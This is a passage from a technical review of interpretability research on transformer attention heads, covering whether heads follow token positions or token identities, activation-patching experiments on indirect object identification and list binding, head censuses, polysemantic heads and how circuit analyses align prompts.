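| 300 | 6 / 40 | 4 / 50 | 5 / 80 |

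The gap is large, but it is only indirect evidence about attention heads, since nobody measured heads in these models. The selection of models also favoured the letter task, because the study kept only those that scored at least 85% on it at 16 tokens and set no such requirement for the number task. The fall in GPT 5.4's number score from 98% to 8% is more persuasive, because that model could clearly do the task on short inputs.

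### Moving vectors and moving text

The definitions involve rearranging the vectors that enter a head, but the scores come from rearranging the text and rerunning the whole model. The two operations differ because the earlier layers also process the rearranged text.

In GPT-2, position enters the attention scores only through the token vectors, so rearranging those vectors moves the position information with them. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes every head in GPT-2 symbolic, including layer 4 head 11, the model's clearest previous-token head. Rearranging the text instead gives the sensible answer that this head follows positions, because each place in the new text gets its usual position vector.

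Urrutia and colleagues studied rotary models, where position enters the attention score directly, but earlier layers in these models can also write position into the token vectors. Suppose an early head marks each line of the colour list with its number, and a later head attends to the line marked "third". If we swap the vectors of two lines, the marks move with them and the later head appears symbolic. If we swap the text instead, the early head marks the new third line, and the later head appears positional.

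Both results are valid, because moving vectors tests only what this head responds to, while moving text also tests the layers before it. If a head's attention follows moved vectors but stays in place when the text moves, then earlier layers are supplying the position. Exchanging vectors is a form of activation patching, which researchers have also used to study how models connect names with attributes.

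### Blocks or single tokens

The result can also depend on how much text we swap at a time. Take "lamp fox desk owl lamp" and an induction head that, from the final "lamp", gives 0.6 of its attention to "fox" and 0.1 to "owl". The scores compare its attention to the second and fourth places before and after a swap:

| Swap | New text | Attention at places 2 and 4 | Positional score | Symbolic score |
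|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp fox" with "desk owl" | desk owl lamp fox lamp | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.32 | 1 |
| "fox" with "owl" | lamp owl desk fox lamp | 0.6, 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 |

The head attends to whatever comes after the earlier "lamp", so it follows neither the word "fox" nor the second place. It still looks symbolic when blocks are swapped, because "fox" stays next to "lamp" and attention moves with "fox". When single words are swapped instead, "owl" comes after "lamp", so attention stays at the second place and the head looks positional.

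Moving vectors gives the same result as the block swap here, because the vector at "fox" contains the information that "fox" came after "lamp". *Positional kernels of attention heads*, an essay on GPT-2, treats an induction head's keys the same way, counting information about the previous token as part of the content at a position. This convention is reasonable, but it means that a "symbolic" head may be responding to a token's neighbour rather than to the token itself. The follow-up's letter task avoids the problem because each pair of characters is one token, so a swap can't separate them.

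Grammatical roles cause a similar problem. A head that attends to the subject would stay on the first word when "Anna saw Ben." becomes "Ben saw Anna.", so it would score as positional. The colour list avoids this problem because its lines can be swapped without changing their meaning, which is rarely true of ordinary prose. A better test for a head that may follow roles is to move the subject without changing its role, as in "Yesterday Anna saw Ben."

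### Testing the average pattern

In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) looks for positional heads without rearranging any text. The method averages a head's attention patterns over a few texts, using 64 tokens, and checks whether the average depends only on offset. If it does, shifting every row and column by one place leaves the average unchanged. Thornton measures how far the average departs from this on a scale where a random matrix scores 1, and calls a head positional if it scores below 0.5.

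In GPT-2 small, this test identifies seven of the 144 heads, including layer 4 head 11. In Gemma-2-2B, the base version of the model that Urrutia and colleagues tested, it identifies ten of 208, spread through the middle layers rather than concentrated in the early ones.

Thornton replaced the attention of these ten heads with fixed patterns based on offset. Perplexity stayed almost the same, at 0.998 times its original value. Doing the same to the ten heads that scored as least positional raised it by 12.8%. This is strong evidence that the first ten heads can work on this kind of text without using content. But a head that can be replaced this way isn't necessarily positional. In GPT-2 small, seven content heads could also run on their own average patterns with no loss, as long as they kept the full table and not just one value per offset.

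The two tests give different results for Gemma partly because their requirements differ. Thornton's test requires the average weight to depend on offset alone across a stretch of 64 tokens. Urrutia and colleagues' positional score requires only that attention to a few widely spaced lines stays in place after a swap, and a head with diffuse attention meets this requirement easily. Many of the early heads with high positional scores may be diffuse, and the symbolic score would help to identify them because it would also be high.

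Thornton's count also depends on which texts go into the average. Across five sets of texts and lengths, the number of positional heads in GPT-2 small ranged from three to seven. Layer 0 head 1 was positional in all five, and the heads whose classification changed were mostly close to the threshold.

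## Do interventions show that models track places or words?

Swapping blocks of text shows whether a head's attention stays in place or moves with the words. But the swap also changes what earlier layers compute, so it doesn't show which information determined where the head attended. To find that out, researchers change one internal value and keep the text the same.

The standard example is indirect object identification. A model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. On 100,000 such sentences, the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time. Three late heads, called name movers, attend from the last word to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the prediction. On average,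 they give 0.59 of their attention to the right name.

That figure fits two explanations. The name movers could avoid attending to the word "John", or to the place where the repeated name first occurred. Swapping the first two names doesn't distinguish these explanations. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name first occurs in the other place, so both explanations still predict attention to "Mary". Role matching makes the name movers look consistent across the two sentences, because they attend to the unrepeated name in both, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

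Activation patching can show whether a model tracks positions or words. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the procedure with landmarks. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the value of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's value with the stored one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling the location. To separate positions from words, researchers choose the two prompts so that tracking the position and tracking the word would lead to different answers.

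### Two signals in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues patched the output of four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they call S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, the repeated name). From the last word, these heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output makes the name movers attend less to the first "John" by changing their queries. This output could contain a token signal (the name "John"), a position signal (where "John" first occurred), or both.

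To find out, Wang and colleagues always ran the model on the original sentence but took the four heads' output from an altered one. The names in the table are examples:

| Names in the altered sentence | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (unaltered) | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | random | original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | inverted | original | 1.77 |
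| John, Mary, John | original | inverted | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | random | inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

The logit difference is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A difference of 3.55 means "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John", and a negative difference means "John" is more likely.

Both signals matter, but position matters more. The model still favours "Mary" when only the token signal is wrong, but switches to "John" when only the position signal is wrong. Wang and colleagues summarize the results as 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where an original signal counts as 1, an inverted one as −1 and a random one as 0. The formula is off by 0.28 on average, under 8% of the baseline. All six results are higher than it predicts, so something other than these heads' output probably gives "Mary" a small constant advantage.

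Patching from sentences with longer openings, which shift both occurrences of "John" equally, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the position signal isn't an absolute index. Wang and colleagues expect the signal to mostly encode the distance between the two occurrences. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* instead describes it as an instruction to avoid the first name or to avoid the second. Longer openings can't distinguish between these explanations because they change neither the distance nor the order. Adding words between the two occurrences of "John" would change only the distance.

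The S-inhibition heads don't attend directly to the first "John", so they must get its place from earlier heads. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and two induction heads attend to the word after it. Patching an altered position signal into these heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in a different name at the same place had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore find their target by token but pass on its place, so token matching would describe their attention well but misrepresent what they contribute.

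### Three ways to find the right item

With only two names, the model has two places to distinguish. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups, such as a person and what they love. Earlier studies, mostly of short lists, had concluded that models find the answer by its group's place in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this positional account with two others. In the lexical account, the model uses the word in the question to find the group that contains it. In the reflexive account, the model has already identified the answer and uses a pointer to the answer word.

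They separated the three with pairs of prompts like this:

| Place | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The patch replaces the last token's vector in the original prompt with the one from the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector carries a place (the second group), the model should answer "jam". If it carries the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

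"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch might carry over a finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original. The model didn't answer "cod" until they patched one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the vector held a pointer that couldn't produce an answer without the matching word in the text.

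They tested nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. The same pattern appeared throughout. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, position determined the answer when the patched place was at the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers fitted none of the three accounts but clustered around the patched place, so the model seems to have had imprecise information about position. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that the positional account worked at the edges of the list in this model and much less well in the middle.

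The blurring gets worse as the list grows. Padding shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list made little difference, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

Whether the lexical or reflexive mechanism dominates depends on where the answer comes within its group. For "What does Tim love?", the answer comes last, so the vector at "tea" can contain information about "Tim", and the lexical mechanism dominates. For "Who loves tea?", the answer comes first, so the causal mask prevents "Tim" from receiving information about "tea", and the reflexive mechanism dominates.

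Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

The groups picked out by position, word and pointer are p, l and r. A square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on the place in the list, and the w's are learned weights. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A version that always picked the group at p scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for guessing evenly among the groups.

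The 0.44 understates how useful position is, because a rule that predicts only one group gets no credit for near misses. With the bell curve and without the other two terms, the average was 0.76. All three mechanisms contribute, but blurred position alone explains a good deal.

These figures come from prompts in which the mechanisms conflict. In ordinary text the mechanisms agree, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the word or the pointer, the model consistently gave the shared answer. A 20% share for position therefore means that position decides a fifth of the conflicts, not that the model uses position a fifth of the time.

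### The mix differs between models

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same test on 22 models, with 29,000 prompts for each. These are the percentages for five of them:

| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.2 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
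| Command R7B | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

The first three models use rotary encoding in the standard way. The last two are hybrids, which vary the position encoding between layers or omit it from some layers. Of the three mechanisms, the positional one had the largest share in all 13 standard models, and either the lexical or the reflexive one did in all nine hybrids.

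Enouen and Galhotra conclude that standard rotary models rely primarily on position. That conclusion is generous, because the lexical and reflexive shares together exceed the positional share in nine of the 13 models. However, some of the answers that fit none of the three mechanisms probably come from imprecise tracking of position, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results.

These model families differ in much more than position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that another team had trained with the same settings. On a task about objects in boxes, limiting half the layers to nearby tokens didn't reduce the positional share (19.4%, against 17.6% without the limit), but also removing rotary encoding from the other half reduced it to 10.0%. A simple classifier could then read a box's place in the list from the model's vectors 82.7% of the time, down from 94.8%,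 but it could still identify the object in the box about 99% of the time. This supports the idea that these models rely more on words because their information about places is worse.

Training data can also change how much a model relies on position versus words. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied mostly on position in lists of up to eight objects, while a model trained on images and text relied mostly on the words.

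### Both signals in one head

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched whole token vectors, to which many heads contribute. The mixture could therefore arise because some heads are purely positional and others purely symbolic. Each head would then still have one correct way of matching.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found information about both order and words in the same heads. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in boxes and picked the nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, they kept the queried object the same and compared how a head's queries line up with the key of the box in the matching place and with the keys of the other boxes. The difference identifies the directions in the keys that carry order. A second comparison, which changed the queried object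 instead, gave the directions that carry the word.

Lee and colleagues then swapped the order and word parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

Patching part of a vector also risks changing the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives a small example. A network turns its input x into the numbers (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. An input of 1 gives the numbers (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. A patch from a run with an input of 3, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, changes them to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 3, just as if the patch had replaced the third number, which normally determines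 the output. Lee and colleagues derived their direction from how queries and keys vary together, rather than searching for one that changed the result. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

If a head does combine order and words, neither position matching nor token matching describes it fully. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the first name in a list and 1 to the score of "Ann". In the list "Ann, Joe, Pete, Tim", Ann gets a weight of 0.71 and the others get 0.10 each. If Ann and Joe swap places, both get 0.37 and the other two get 0.13 each. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.80 whether we match them by position or by token. A researcher who used only one method would probably call the head fairly consistent and attribute the remaining difference to noise, even though the head follows two exact rules.

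The best way to match heads may also depend on the input. If individual heads behave as the whole model did in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, matching by position would work better at the ends of a long list than in the middle.

In these experiments, "position" means a group's place in the list, counted in groups, rather than a token's index or offset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the same results when they varied the wording of each group, and similar ones with moderate amounts of filler between groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, though, position information nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. A head that always attends to the second group can look variable under ordinary position matching because the first group is longer in some prompts. To match it properly, we would have to label each token with the number of its group, which is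 closer to role matching.

### Patching needs an alignment too

A patch copies a value from a token in one prompt to a token in another, so the researcher must first decide which tokens correspond. This is true even when the experiment is meant to help choose between position matching and token matching.

The simplest method is to patch at the same index in both prompts, which works only if they line up token for token. If "Mary" were two tokens in one of the prompts, everything after it would shift by one position, and the patch could put the vector for "John" at "and". Wang and colleagues avoided this by using only single-token names, places and objects. They also averaged head outputs separately for each sentence template, because the same position can have a different grammatical role in another template.

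Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched only the last token in their main experiments, which avoids much of the problem because every prompt has a last token. Enouen and Galhotra patched several tokens near the end. Because their models' chat formats differ in length, they matched tokens by role, such as the question mark and the colon. The earliest token they patched was eighth from the end in Gemma 2 and twelfth in Qwen3.

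*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, lets researchers choose the token to patch separately for each input, so they can patch prompts of different lengths. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the index of the correct answer depends on how long the question is. For most tasks, the benchmark's baselines test a few hand-picked locations and keep the one that scores best at each layer. A failed patch may therefore mean only that none of the chosen locations was the right one.

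## Does one head do the same thing on every input?

Comparing a head's attention patterns only makes sense if some of its behaviour carries over from one input to the next. If the head behaves differently on different inputs, each behaviour may need its own way of aligning the inputs, and a single consistency score will average over the different behaviours.

### A census of one model's heads

Oskin measured where every head in Mistral-7B attends on ordinary prose, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and 102,400 query tokens in all. Leaving out attention sinks, the study sorted each head's attention into twelve operations according to where the key token stands:

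| Key token | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| The query token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| A content word 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, but matching a middle layer's vector instead of the token | 1.7% |
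| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| The start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
| A number or formatting token | 3.2% |
| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| None of these (commas, articles and the like, 65 or more tokens back) | 17.3% |

Few heads specialise in a single operation. Oskin measured each head's purity as the share of its attention that goes to its most common operation. One head was near-pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. For the median head, the most common operation received only 23% of the attention.

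Heads look much purer with broader categories. Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the query token itself, 20% to the previous token, 30% to the tokens 2 to 8 back, 15% to those 9 to 16 back and 20% to those 17 to 64 back. Its purity is 30%. Merging these five operations into one called "local" raises its purity to 95%. When Oskin grouped the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as near-pure local heads, 159 mixed two families, and the remaining 674 mixed local attention with attention to distant words of both kinds.

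Merging categories can only raise purity, and with a single category every head would be perfectly pure, so 191 is no more accurate a count than one. But merging helps explain why earlier studies found so many specialised heads, since a label like "local head" covers several of the census's operations.

A diffuse head can still be consistent. A head that spreads its attention smoothly over the last 64 tokens on every input would still count as diffuse in the census. The shares also pool all the query tokens, so a head that attends only to the previous token half the time and only to a distant name the other half gets the same shares as one that always splits its attention equally between the two. Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once, but pooled shares can't show whether a head runs them at once or in turn. Calculating the purity for each query token and then averaging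 would show the difference.

The categories also differ greatly in size. For 490 heads, the most common operation was attending to distant content words, but that category can cover well over a thousand tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over a long passage would probably be assigned to that category too.

A census of heads on novels alone would also miss what some heads do on other kinds of text. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) traced which heads contribute to predictions in Llama 2-7B. Heads that attend to the previous token or join the pieces of a word mattered on nearly all text, while others were active only in particular domains, such as code or multilingual text.

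### Near tokens and distant tokens

Comparing the same head across inputs may also require different alignments at different distances. Mistral-7B uses rotary encoding, with 64 rotation speeds per head. Slow rotations suit matching by content, and Oskin found that the 15 slowest contribute 59% of the score between a query token and a distant key token. If all 64 contributed equally, the figure would be 23%.

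To test whether distant matches depend on position, Oskin hid seven-digit codes in long documents and asked the model for them by name. It still found every code when all the distant tokens had been given the same position. Removing all but the 15 slowest rotations from keys more than 1,024 tokens back raised the prediction loss by only 0.032 nats, and by 0.007 when the cut started at 4,096 tokens. Position therefore matters mostly for nearby tokens. (Keeping only the 15 fastest instead raised the loss by 6.85 nats, but it also destroyed the attention sink, so that comparison says little about distant matches.)

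The model retains word order at a distance. Early heads, many of which attend to the previous token, seem to write information about a token's neighbours into its vector while the token is still close by. When all the distant positions were collapsed into one, the model still correctly identified which of two distant mentions came first in 75% of 40 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

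These results describe the model's answers better than its individual heads. When Oskin shifted the positions of distant tokens by up to 64 places, attention scores stayed flat in only 391 of the 1,024 heads. Still, for a head that mixes local and distant attention, it would make sense to match nearby tokens by offset and distant ones by token or content.

### Three behaviours in one head

The census sorts attention into categories chosen in advance. Luger and colleagues instead used HeadVis to look at what single heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do across a wide range of text. One early-layer head, which earlier work had linked to tracking line width, attends from each line break to a previous one.

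On general text, the head also attends between the pieces of split years and long words. Claude's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". No single alignment suits all three behaviours. Matching by offset works for the pieces of a year or word, which are always one token apart in these examples, while line breaks can be any distance apart but can be matched by token.

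A head may represent tokens similarly even when they look different to us, so Luger and colleagues also examined its internal vectors. They took the token pairs with the largest outputs from the head, collected the query, key and output vectors for each, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the pairs formed separate clusters for years, words and line breaks. The researchers treat such clusters only as a hint, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score. But together with the attention patterns, the clusters made them fairly confident that the head is "polysemantic", meaning that it has several unrelated behaviours.

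Even for years, the head's behaviour varied. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features that drove them had shown any sign of a cut-off.

### A head with one general behaviour, perhaps

The multiple-choice head is a less clear case. It sits in a middle layer, and earlier work found that it attends to the correct option and copies its label. On general text it also attends to other things, for example when the model classifies the sentiment of a passage or continues a dialogue between two speakers. By the standard applied to the previous head, that looks like several behaviours.

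But the head's queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, with no clusters. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the head always copies what it attends to, and it always attends for the same kind of reason. A feature at the key token marks some content as relevant, and a feature at the query token indicates that the model is about to produce content of that kind.

The features differ from one kind of text to another, so the researchers checked whether the head processes them the same way. They started with the feature for "correct answer" and looked for others that become similar to it after passing through the head's key matrix. They found features that mark relevant content in other settings, although these are nearly unrelated to "correct answer" before the head processes them. The same check on the years feature in the line-width head found only other features about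 years.

The study's conclusion that the multiple-choice head has a single behaviour is tentative. It rests on only a handful of examples, and the description "attends to relevant content" is too vague to test, because almost anything a head attends to could be called relevant afterwards.

### Changing the prompt in a known task

Indirect object identification allows a sharper test, because researchers already have an account of what each head does. According to that account, GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the model on prompts where the account should fail. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, so both names are repeated. A second also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so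 "Mary" occurs three times.

The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the right name. The circuit is the set of heads and connections that are responsible, according to the original account.

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit traced on the new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

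The model does worse on the new prompts but still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Surprisingly, the original circuit does much better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, by replacing everything outside the circuit with average values. Only "John" was repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit has no connection that would carry information about a second "Mary". On the new prompts it therefore detects only the repeated "John", which is enough to identify the answer.

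The isolated circuit also makes the heads' attention look steadier than it is. Inside the circuit, most heads' attention to their usual target changed by no more than 0.05 between the old prompts and the new ones. In the whole model, several heads changed more, including the name movers.

Nainani and colleagues also traced new circuits for the new prompts, using the whole model. Both new circuits contained all 26 components and 110 connections of the original, plus 10 or 20 more connections that carry information about the extra occurrences of "Mary". This is good evidence that the model reuses the same heads for the new prompts.

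Whether the reused heads do the same thing depends on how we label the tokens. On the original prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which is both the repeated name and the name of the giver. On the new prompts, "Mary" is repeated too, and layer 8 head 6 splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Its behavior is consistent across the two sets of prompts if we label its target "a repeated name", but not if we label it "the giver". Heads 3 and 9 in layer 7 still attend mostly to the second "John", so "the giver" fits them better. But the second "John" is also the most recent name, so we can't tell from these prompts whether those heads attend to it for that reason or because it names the giver.

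The previous-token heads also differ from one another. At the words just after the two names, layer 4 head 11 attends back to both names about equally, whatever their order. Layer 2 head 2 attends back by the same offset for both names, but much more strongly to whichever came first.

### What the head reads under different templates

A head can also attend to the same word for different reasons. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for each of up to 3,000 indirect-object prompts, leaving out those the model got wrong. The prompts had 15 wordings, each with a version that names the recipient first ("Mary and John … John gave") and one that names the giver first ("John and Mary … John gave").

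The comparison works like this:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight. The vector at each token is a sum of what earlier components have written there, so the attention score can be split up in the same way.
2. Break the head's query and key matrices, multiplied together, into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. What one earlier component wrote along one of these directions is a candidate signal.
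3. Rank the candidates by how much they contribute to the attention weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below 2.5 times an even share. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.
4. Do the same for the heads that sent those signals, and so on back to the input. The result is the circuit for one prompt.
5. Compare two circuits by the connections and directions they use. The distance is 1 minus the number they share, divided by the number that occur in either. If each has three and they share two, four occur in total and the distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.
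6. Group the circuits by distance, and pick from each group the one that is closest on average to the others.
7. For each head in two of these representative circuits, add up the incoming signals on one side, scale the sum to length 1, and take the cosine similarity.

For example, suppose a head receives the signals (3, 0) and (1, 3) in one circuit. They add up to (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. If its signals in the other circuit add up to (−4, 3), that scales to (−0.8, 0.6), and the similarity is −0.64 + 0.36, or −0.28. The similarity can be negative because signals, unlike attention weights, can have negative entries.

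The method assumes that the directions in step 2 correspond to something the model uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) supports this assumption. The researchers trained a small artificial model whose features they could observe directly, and the directions lined up with the features the head needed to detect.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two distinct groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording rather than by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they did not separate clearly by either name order or wording.

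Some heads in GPT-2 small, such as layer 5 head 9, received nearly the same signals whether the recipient came first or second. But for layer 9 head 9, one of the name movers, the signals in the two cases had a negative similarity on the query side and a similarity near zero on the key side. Matching by role does not show this difference. The signals seem to mark the recipient as the second item of a pair when it comes second, and to carry more general cues about parallel structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions from examples of each signal, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

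The similarities also come from only two prompts, one per group, which differ in names and wording as well as name order. The close match at layer 5 head 9 shows that differences in names and wording don't always matter, but they could explain part of the gap at layer 9 head 9.

In another experiment, Franco and colleagues gave the multilingual model mGPT prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used mostly the same components in all four languages. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Many of the signals passing between those components were therefore specific to a language.

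### One mechanism with different settings

The result for layer 9 head 9 could also come from one mechanism with a setting that can take two values. The patching experiments by Wang, Variengien and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which of the two positions to avoid. That signal has to change when the names swap positions, so we would expect such a mechanism to produce opposite signals on the query side.

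Those experiments also provide some direct support, because an inverted position signal made the model switch to the wrong name. The name movers could evidently use a signal from one template in the other. This doesn't explain everything. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so if the same head reversed its query signal to pick the other name, we might expect the two names' key signals to be opposites too. But the key-side similarity was near zero.

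In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies in a task that requires copying a token from an earlier sequence. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits also differed when the researchers repeated the extraction with words of the same frequency, so some of the variation came from the method.

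A finding of "no difference" is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer". Their tests detected two mechanisms in the six models where removing components had already shown that the rules relied on different parts. However, they didn't examine token positions or features inside a component, so their results can't settle what layer 9 head 9 is doing.

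A head's effect on the answer is an even less reliable guide to whether its behaviour has changed. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied the heads in Pythia models that respond to the examples in a prompt. On tasks where the model had to infer a rule for labelling pairs of numbers, some of these heads consistently pushed against the right label, and removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the 410-million-parameter model, a group of heads that pushed against the right answer on one of these tasks pushed towards the right answer when the model had to give antonyms.

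A head can help in some cases and hurt in others without changing its role. Wang mentions earlier work on heads that suppress words from the prompt when other components predict them too strongly. Such a head would follow the same rule throughout, helping when the prediction is wrong and hurting when it is right. The model also scored only 54.6% on one of the number tasks, where guessing would give 50%, so the right answer may not be a very meaningful reference point there.

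### What would decide between the two readings

Much of the disagreement is about how general a description of a head can be. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises naming heads after the task on which researchers found them, partly because heads often have several functions. The multiple-choice head shows the risk of too narrow a name. But a broad enough description will fit any head, so the description has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

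The line-width head attends from the end of a year, a word or a line to its beginning. A single rule could plausibly cover all three cases: the head attends from the end of any unit to its beginning. But that rule predicts that the head should attend from "990" to "1" just as it does from "776" to "1", and the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986. This cut-off counts against the general rule, but it doesn't prove that the head has three separate behaviours, because describing them separately doesn't explain the cut-off either.

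Luger and colleagues suggest two stronger tests. If a head seems to have several behaviours, one could try to build a separate head for each and check that together they reproduce the original. If a head seems to have only one, someone would have to describe that behaviour precisely enough to check the description against every example in a large collection of text. Nobody has yet run either test on these two heads.

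Removing a head is less informative because it shows that the head matters but not what it does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that if a head has several functions, removing it disrupts all of them at once.

When a head reads different signals under two templates, the most direct way to test whether it uses one mechanism or two is to swap the signals. Researchers can take prompts that differ only in the order of the names and move the query signal of layer 9 head 9 from one to the other, then the key signals, then both. If the head uses one mechanism with two settings, the swapped signals should redirect its attention predictably. If they only disrupt its attention, the head probably has two ways of finding the name, and researchers should compare its attention patterns separately for each order.

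## How does alignment change which heads a circuit analysis finds?

To trace a circuit like the one for indirect object identification, researchers score the connections between a model's components on many prompts and combine the scores. This requires an alignment between the prompts, just as comparing attention patterns does. A poor alignment can leave important connections out of the circuit and include many that hardly matter.

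### From patching to pooled scores

Activation patching could in principle test every connection, or edge, between two components. But GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, and each test needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs. It runs the model on a clean prompt and on an altered one, and takes the difference between the sending component's outputs. It then multiplies this by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's answer changes with the receiving component's input:

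score(u → v) = (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ and z*ᵤ are the outputs of component u on the clean and altered prompts, and M measures the answer, usually as a logit difference. If the outputs differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Patching that edge should raise M by about 0.7 if M is roughly linear in the output of u.

This calculation scores each edge separately at each token of each prompt. A circuit is supposed to describe a task rather than a single sentence, so researchers have to pool the scores. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier studies did this.

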